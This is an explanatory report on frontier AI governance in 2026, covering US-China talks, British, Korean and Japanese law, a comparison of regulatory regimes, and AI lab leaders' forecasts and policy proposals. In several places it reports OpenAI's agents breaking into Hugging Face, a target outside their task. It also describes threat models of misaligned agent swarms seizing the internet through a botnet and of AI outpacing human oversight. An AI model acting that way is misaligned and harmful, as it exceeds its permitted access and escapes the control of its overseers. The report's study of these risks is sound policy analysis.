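The US and China differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the two sides had agreed to use that term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and wrote of "AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Asked about this, the ministry said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects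 the US side's wording", Mint reported. The reply politely avoided both agreeing with Trump and contradicting him, and Beijing kept using its own term. Agreement on the word would have meant little, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

The two leaders also did not agree to slow AI development. The day after the summit, Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead, and that he didn't want to share the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

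The channel could still be useful. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing would need to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack, and Washington would need a way to explain. But as Berkowitz points out, the announcement left open which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would be on the line for each country.

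Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed fairly specific things the next round could settle. The two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what would follow if one side didn't report. The account also wanted to bring more countries' views into the talks. It quoted a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested his state could move ahead of the federal government in building trust. In a Caixin column of 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed a more ambitious subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

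Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent is therefore the only public source for the military commitment, and the public cannot tell which decisions it covers.

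On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but it reported no details about the guardrails or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The separate dialogue between He's and Bessent's teams was due a week later. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the date, 27 November, and were preparing for the meeting through the trade mechanism. It is not clear whether the meeting took place that day or what, if anything, it produced.

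## What do the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan require, and how do the regimes compare?

The United Kingdom has one of the best-known government bodies for testing frontier models, but no law requires developers to give it their models. South Korea has a binding law with a compute threshold and very small fines. Japan's AI law has no penalties.

### The summit and the institute

Britain's approach dates from 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in the summer and hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Several leading developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at about the same time.

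In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). CSIS sees the new name as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety. The Paris summit, for example, was called an "AI Action Summit". But the name is weak evidence of what AISI works on. In November 2026 it was warning the prime minister about AI systems that might build their successors, which is as much a safety concern as anything discussed at the Bletchley summit.

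AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay its release. It depends on agreements with developers, who get a free evaluation from government scientists and some independent support for their safety claims. The arrangement works as long as the developers want it to and their own government doesn't object.

Both conditions came under strain in 2026. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release, which raised fears that new models would stay under American control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. If the block covered Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may have had little choice.

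Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that testing had resumed and that it included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says testing resumed after work with developers and the US government. A decision in Washington can therefore stop Britain from testing frontier models, and a British law might not fix that. Parliament could fine a company for withholding a model, but the company would still have to obey American export controls.

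Some peers want the institute to have legal powers anyway. Lord Tarassenko proposed three related amendments to a cybersecurity bill, citing the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, a critical essay in a left-wing magazine, Hansen quotes the pledge and says Keir Starmer's government soon abandoned it for weaker arrangements. The government never introduced a bill to enact the pledge.

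By January 2026, people worried about business and people worried about safety were both complaining about the delay. In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, one speaker said that the government had "stalled" and that companies were expected to prepare for potentially heavy rules without knowing what they would be. Another exchange that month, also published by Westminster Brief, set out the government's alternative, in which existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields and use AISI's findings. That could work for a medical tool or a trading system, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

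Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and did not revive the bill. The current session of Parliament began in May 2026, so Mondaq expects the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, in late 2027 at the earliest. The government could introduce a frontier AI bill before then but has shown no sign of doing so. A backbench bill to prohibit superintelligence has no government support.

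Narayan defended the absence of a law at Labour's conference in the autumn by saying that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, responded to the copyright claim by saying that the minister was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a lawsuit from the owner and does not amount to a ban on developing models. A developer can also license the material or train in another country.

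Breese's account of Getty Images' case against Stability AI shows how easily the last option defeats the argument. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. A shortage of British data centres also does not protect British hospitals from a system trained in Texas.

### What the government did instead

The UK's main legislative effort has been the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It mostly concerns operators of essential services, such as health, energy and water, and would extend existing rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As of 30 November 2026, the bill had not become law.

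Narayan said on 12 October that the government would consider adding protections against AI incidents and would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation are to follow.

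Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. On her reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Miller, who is from an AI company, describes a much narrower power in the opinion piece *Cyber security*. He says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while reporting near misses remains voluntary.

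The two accounts may be compatible, since a power to gather information after an incident could include inspections and tests. But the trigger matters more than the list of powers, because a government that has to wait for an incident can't use the clause to examine a model before release. The scope was still vague in late November, when MPs debated the bill. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. If Smith is right, the clause, a late addition to a bill about something else, is the closest Britain has come to a statutory power over frontier developers.

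The government refused to go further when peers proposed a last-resort power for a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that threatened essential services, national security or life. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is a good objection to relying on a shutdown power to control superintelligence, but a weaker one to the power the peers proposed, because a rogue agent in a British data centre would be within the government's reach.

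### Burnham's position in December 2026

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he had needed persuading to give AI a minister in the Cabinet, but was now "extremely relieved" he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. That weekend, a cyberattack apparently aided by AI tools had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham had received a letter from AISI, dated 29 November, which the government then published.

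Burnham read aloud the letter's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this. The business magazine Inc. Russia summarises the reasoning. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes they miss could affect the next generation of models. This can happen well before research is fully automated. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so outsiders learn about them late. Against this, AISI mentions shortages of computing power and training data, and admits that many of the figures come from the developers.

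The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine, and dangerous uses stay out of reach of bad actors.

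Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these points. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

None of this binds developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered to evaluate their models. The standards AISI is drafting on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk will be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), which leaves open the possibility of a law later.

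The route through the G20 will be slow. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* puts the Manchester summit in November 2027, while Inc. Russia reports that AISI thinks AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably during 2027. In September 2026, the G20's members also endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles, which discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. Burnham's third guardrail, independent checking, is the most likely to meet resistance there.

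### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the industry, with provisions on research, data centres and training. It also regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and lending, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. These parts resemble the EU's rules on applications.

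Article 32, the frontier provision, covers systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a threshold set by government decree at 10^26 FLOP, the American figure. Under the decree, whether a system qualifies also depends on how advanced its technology is and how seriously it could affect people. A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't require the company to publish a safety framework, so Korean officials may learn more from these provisions than the public does.

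The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and it applies to three breaches: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea when the Act requires one, and disobeying an order from the ministry. The ministry therefore could not immediately fine a developer for skipping its risk assessment. It would first have to investigate and order the developer to comply. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so in December 2026 they were still mostly theoretical.

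A frontier developer could easily afford a fine of this size, though it could still matter to a company that cares about its reputation or wants contracts with the Korean government. The ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a breach is probably the more serious threat.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, which the Diet passed in May 2025, mainly sets out what the government will do. It creates an AI strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, and requires the government to write a national AI plan. It sets no compute threshold and defines no class of frontier models.

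Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. When improper use of AI harms someone's rights, the government can study the case and then give companies guidance and advice. Existing laws, including those on personal data and copyright, still apply with their own penalties.

Although the Act is binding law, it is close to a voluntary system in substance. It gives officials a legal basis for asking questions, which AISI in London lacks. That may matter more in a country where companies usually follow official guidance than it would in California, but the Act is so new that no one has tested this with a reluctant foreign laboratory.

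### What CSIS found in nine frameworks

A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 compares nine documents on frontier AI. Six are American state bills: California's S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's S.B. 315, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The others are the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

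All nine contain the same four duties. A developer must:

1. write and maintain a safety framework;
2. assess the risks of its models;
3. take measures to reduce those risks;
4. publish the framework, possibly with parts removed.

Nearly all nine also include security measures such as protecting model weights, though Anthropic's proposal does not. All but RAISE and the Seoul commitments protect whistleblowers. The nine differ much more on outside evaluation. Illinois requires it and Michigan's bill would too, while California and New York require only disclosure, as would the Massachusetts bill.

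CSIS found more disagreement about scope, of four kinds.

The regimes differ in who has duties and which models are covered. S.B. 1047 would have spread duties more widely than any of the others. The EU's FLOP threshold is a tenth of the one in most of the state bills. Michigan's bill sets its threshold in dollars rather than FLOP, covering a developer that has spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on all its models in the past year. This is apparently meant to catch cheap but capable systems like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost $6 million.

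The EU's Code also lists societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that the state bills leave out. The EU's definition of a catastrophe is broader too. CSIS concludes that the EU's regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law.

CSIS's sample is too narrow to support its claim that the four shared duties are "an emerging global baseline". Six of the nine documents come from American states that copied from one another, and of those six, two had not passed and a governor had vetoed a third. The sample includes no Asian law and nothing from the UK. South Korea requires risk assessment and mitigation but not a published framework, Japan requires none of the four duties, and in China they appear mainly in guidance and voluntary commitments. The baseline therefore describes Europe and a few American states well, but it describes the rest of the world only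 where companies have made promises.

CSIS's explanation for the agreement is more persuasive. It doubts that Europe exported its model to America, because Biden's executive order came before the finished AI Act and was a reference point for both sides. Instead, the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on all the texts. Bengio worked on the EU's Code after supporting S.B. 1047, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of one of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned. Shared wording in two laws may therefore only mean that their drafters consulted the same people.

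The agreed duties may not work. CSIS itself describes them as a minimum that everyone could accept, and cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

### All the regimes in one table

The table shows, as of December 2026, whether each regime binds companies, whom and what it covers, when it applies, and who checks developers' claims.

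| Regime | Binding force | Scope | Timing | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models above 10^25 FLOP, and others that the Commission designates | Before and after release; weak on purely internal use | AI Office can demand documents and access; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| US federal government | Voluntary, apart from export controls | Developers that agree to take part | Mostly before release | CAISI tests by agreement |
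| California | Binding; fines up to $1 million per violation | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Before and after release, and internal use | State receives reports; no compulsory audit |
| New York, from January 2027 | Binding; fines up to $3 million for repeat violations | As in California | As in California | New state office; no compulsory audit |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Binding; fines as in New York | As in California | As in California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
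| China | Binding for public services; guidance on most severe risks | Services that could influence public opinion, at any level of compute | Before release, then monitoring | Regulator runs a security assessment, mostly of content |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Models that developers share | Mostly before release | AISI tests by agreement |
| South Korea | Binding; fines up to 30 million won, in a grace period | Systems above 10^26 FLOP that meet further criteria | Throughout a system's life | Ministry receives results and can investigate |
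| Japan | Legal duty to cooperate, without penalties | Companies that develop or use AI | Mostly after harm | Government can study cases and advise |

No regime ranks first on every measure. The EU has the largest fines, China has the most demanding requirement before release, Illinois has the firmest rule on independent audits, and the three states deal most clearly with models that are never released outside the laboratory. Britain ranks near the bottom on binding force but higher on outside checks, as long as companies cooperate.

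Model availability doesn't closely match the laws either. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must account for its 7%, perhaps data protection or consumer rules. The difference of four percentage points is at most a rough estimate of the effect of the EU's additional rules, because the two markets differ in other ways.

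### One developer and two models

Suppose a company with a little over $500 million in yearly revenue trains two models from scratch, one with 3×10^25 FLOP and the other with 5×10^26. It offers both to the public as chatbots in all nine places in December 2026. It has made no voluntary commitments.

| Place | Smaller model (3×10^25 FLOP) | Larger model (5×10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security, plus documentation and copyright duties | The same |
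| Sacramento | No frontier duties | Published safety framework and risk summary; reports on internal use; incident reports, normally within 15 days |
| Albany | No frontier duties | From January 2027, much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Springfield | No frontier duties | Registration and incident reports from January 2027; framework and yearly audit from January 2028 |
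| Seoul | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | The same, plus risk assessment, mitigation and incident monitoring if it meets the decree's other criteria |
| Tokyo | Cooperation with government measures | The same |
| London | Nothing specific to frontier AI; AISI may ask to test it | The same |
| Beijing | Security assessment, registration and content labels | The same |
| Washington | Nothing specific to frontier AI; CAISI may ask to test it | The same |

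The smaller model is at three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of the American one, so only the EU treats it as a frontier model. CSIS counted around fifteen real models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one. Even if that count missed several of the largest models, a legislature's choice between these thresholds affects far more models than any difference in the wording of the duties.

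For the larger model, the three states' requirements depend on the company's revenue. If it had earned $450 million in the previous year, they would require only the few duties of a smaller developer. Its EU duties would stay the same because they don't depend on revenue. At that revenue, the maximum fine would be around €15 million in the EU, $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, and about $20,000 in South Korea once the grace period ends.

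Now suppose the company doesn't release the larger model and uses it only to design its successor. China's rules no longer apply, because there is no public service to register. The EU's rules probably don't apply either, although the Commission might argue that they do. California would still require a safety framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York will from January. Under UK and US federal rules, the company could let government scientists examine the model, but it wouldn't have to do so or disclose that the model exists.

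## What do the leaders of AI laboratories say about timelines and risk, and which rules do they ask for?

Most heads of leading AI laboratories expect machines to match or exceed people at most mental work within about a decade, and several think this could end in catastrophe. They agree much less about rules. Since 2023 they have variously asked for licensing, protection from state laws, mandatory testing and a collective slowdown, and some have changed their minds more than once.

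### What each leader forecasts

The forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different events. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from around June 2026, he thinks it likely if scaling laws (the regular improvements that developers see as they use more computation) hold for another year or two. He gave a separate estimate for automated research in January 2026, writing in a passage that Lockwood reproduces that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building its own next generation.

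In his best-known forecast, Sam Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would end in early 2030, and three thousand in late 2032. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's target date for automated research as March 2028. A target is a plan, so it is weaker evidence of what Altman expects than a forecast would be.

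The table gives each leader's clearest dated statements. The country is where the laboratory has its headquarters.

| Leader | Home country | Timeline | Stated risk | Rules asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | United States | Powerful AI: a year or two if trends hold (mid-2026). AI that builds its successor: perhaps one to two years (January 2026) | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | Mandatory testing, power to block a release, a speed limit on self-improvement (2026) |
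| Sam Altman, OpenAI | United States | Superintelligence: perhaps "a few thousand days" (September 2024). Automated researcher: target of March 2028 | AI far beyond our understanding may be beyond our control (November 2026) | Mandatory national rules (September 2026), limits on superintelligence (November 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | AGI: five to ten years (2025) | "Non-zero" and probably not negligible (July 2025) | An industry-wide standards body (2026) |
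| Elon Musk, xAI | United States | AI smarter than any one person: by the end of 2026 or 2027. Smarter than everyone together: about 2030 or 2031 (January 2026) | 10% to 20% chance of human annihilation (2024) | A six-month pause (2023), support for Amodei's plan (September 2026) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | United States | Superintelligence: "now in sight", no date (July 2025) | "Novel safety concerns" (July 2025) | No industry-wide slowdown (September 2026) |
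| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | France | Does not believe in AGI (April 2024) | American companies' influence on other cultures (April 2024) | Rules on applications instead of models (2023), a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act (July 2025) |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | China | AGI: two, five or ten years (July 2024) | No figure | No specific request |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | China | AGI is certain and superintelligence is the eventual goal, no date (September 2025) | No figure | No specific request |
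| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | China | Full superintelligence: unlikely by 2030 (September 2025) | No figure | No specific request, though Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments (2024) |

Liang's range for AGI overlaps with Hassabis's, so short timelines aren't limited to American companies. The Chinese leaders have said much less in public about catastrophe or the law. That may reflect their beliefs, but Chinese executives have good reasons not to campaign publicly over state policy. Their statements also predate Mythos and the agent break-ins of 2026.

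Mensch is the clearest case of a leader whose requests match his beliefs. He told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about "creating God", and he has opposed rules on models since the EU was negotiating its AI Act. His opposition also fits his company's interests, since such rules would have burdened Mistral, which was a small competitor.

The risk figures are also hard to compare, because Musk's number is about annihilation, while Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover disasters that most people would survive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He thinks developers and governments can make the risks "very small". On that view, his 25% is a guess about how people will behave, and it should fall if they adopt the rules he wants.

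### From the extinction statement to "Pacing the Frontier"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Zuckerberg did not. The statement gave no date and proposed no rule, so people who wanted licensing and people who wanted only more research could both sign it.

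Two months earlier, Musk had signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No major laboratory paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

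The next large statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees on 28 July. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among those who signed. The number of signatories was still rising on 2 August, when the programmer Willison (2026) recorded 1,324.

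The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. It argues that each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, yet each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. A way to check on rivals would change this, because a company could then slow down on the condition that its rivals did too.

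Zvi Mowshowitz writes in an issue of his AI newsletter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies. Altman was moving toward a similar position, and told a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars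 in damage. The forecast period ends in September 2027, so this claim is much easier to check than most of the statements in the table.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China and protect models better against theft, so that the United States would not lose its lead because of a slowdown.

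The other leaders replied within days, mostly in support. Altman agreed with the need for pacing and promised evaluators the same access. The next day he added that the laboratories could begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to Google DeepMind's call for a standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology.

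Zuckerberg was the main exception. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model. But Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, commented on the July letter that frontier laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

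Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* is right that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed OpenAI to one step, and Musk made no commitments for xAI.

### What pacing would mean in law

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more specific proposal. They differ on what a rule should limit.

Amodei's second essay proposes five elements for a federal law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they are:

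- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block an unsafe model;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

The waiting period directly targets recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait. Evaluators would have that time to examine the newest model before it influenced anything else. But a company could still use its previous model for research during the wait, and if that model were already good enough at research, the rule would slow self-improvement less than one would expect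 from the limit on generations.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the argument is that even a system that tried to do what people wanted might escape their control if they could no longer understand it. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with its ability to monitor the model reliably.

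The company suggests setting those thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text (lower is better). If a model assigns a probability of one in four to the correct next piece of text every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and will publish its own progress on it.

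Perplexity has an advantage over training computation as a legal threshold because it measures a result, so it would also capture improvements from more efficient methods. But the score depends on which text testers choose and whether the model has seen it before. Like a threshold that counts only initial training, perplexity also largely misses gains from later stages, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside it.

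Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants a permanent halt. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, but it wants to build smarter AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants to outlaw superintelligence, replied to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

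Mowshowitz makes a good objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's point about authoritarian states is an argument against pausing alone, but not against a pause that includes China. Amodei's other two reasons would have to support the whole case against a worldwide pause, and he doesn't say whether he thinks they do.

### How the requests have changed

OpenAI's requests have changed more than Anthropic's. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke their licences. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

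By March 2025, OpenAI wanted much less regulation. In a submission to the White House for its AI Action Plan, it asked the federal government to shield developers from burdensome state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. It cited competition from China, particularly DeepSeek. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", although he had proposed a very similar requirement in 2023.

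In June 2026 OpenAI accepted mandatory testing of the most capable models. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's position that CAISI, the federal testing body, should evaluate these models and recommend precautions, but "not … approve or block deployments". The blueprint would also have displaced state laws on the same risks. At about the same time, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also supported compulsory tests, but he asked for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse a release.

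OpenAI made its strongest request on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". The rules would cover testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports. The company also endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier lobbied against, and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't name a federal bill for Congress to pass. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to impose security duties on developers, hosting companies and users.

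Altman's timeline can't explain these changes. In 2024 he was already talking about superintelligence arriving within a few thousand days, and in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim for it. Two months later the company asked for protection from state rules. Beliefs about risk may explain the last change, since OpenAI attributed its new position on the California bills to a recent jump in capabilities. But the political situation had also changed. In 2025 a new administration wanted deregulation, while by September 2026 OpenAI had to answer for break-ins by its own agents.

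Anthropic's requests also became stronger, but more steadily. Amodei recommended testing and auditing to the Senate in 2023. He then focused on transparency laws because he thought legislators did not yet know enough about the risks to write good rules. He still held that view in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his warning that people were about to receive "almost unimaginable power", yet SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him the same day as saying that transparency legislation was the right place to start. By June he thought the risks had become clear enough for binding tests, and cited Mythos as proof.

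The two companies may still differ over state law. Amodei wants a federal law to be "primarily" a floor, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI has promised to support state bills only until Congress acts.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Critics suspect that talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money. An executive who warns that a product may become more capable than any person is also telling investors that it could be extremely valuable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the leading company decide how fast all the others should develop AI.

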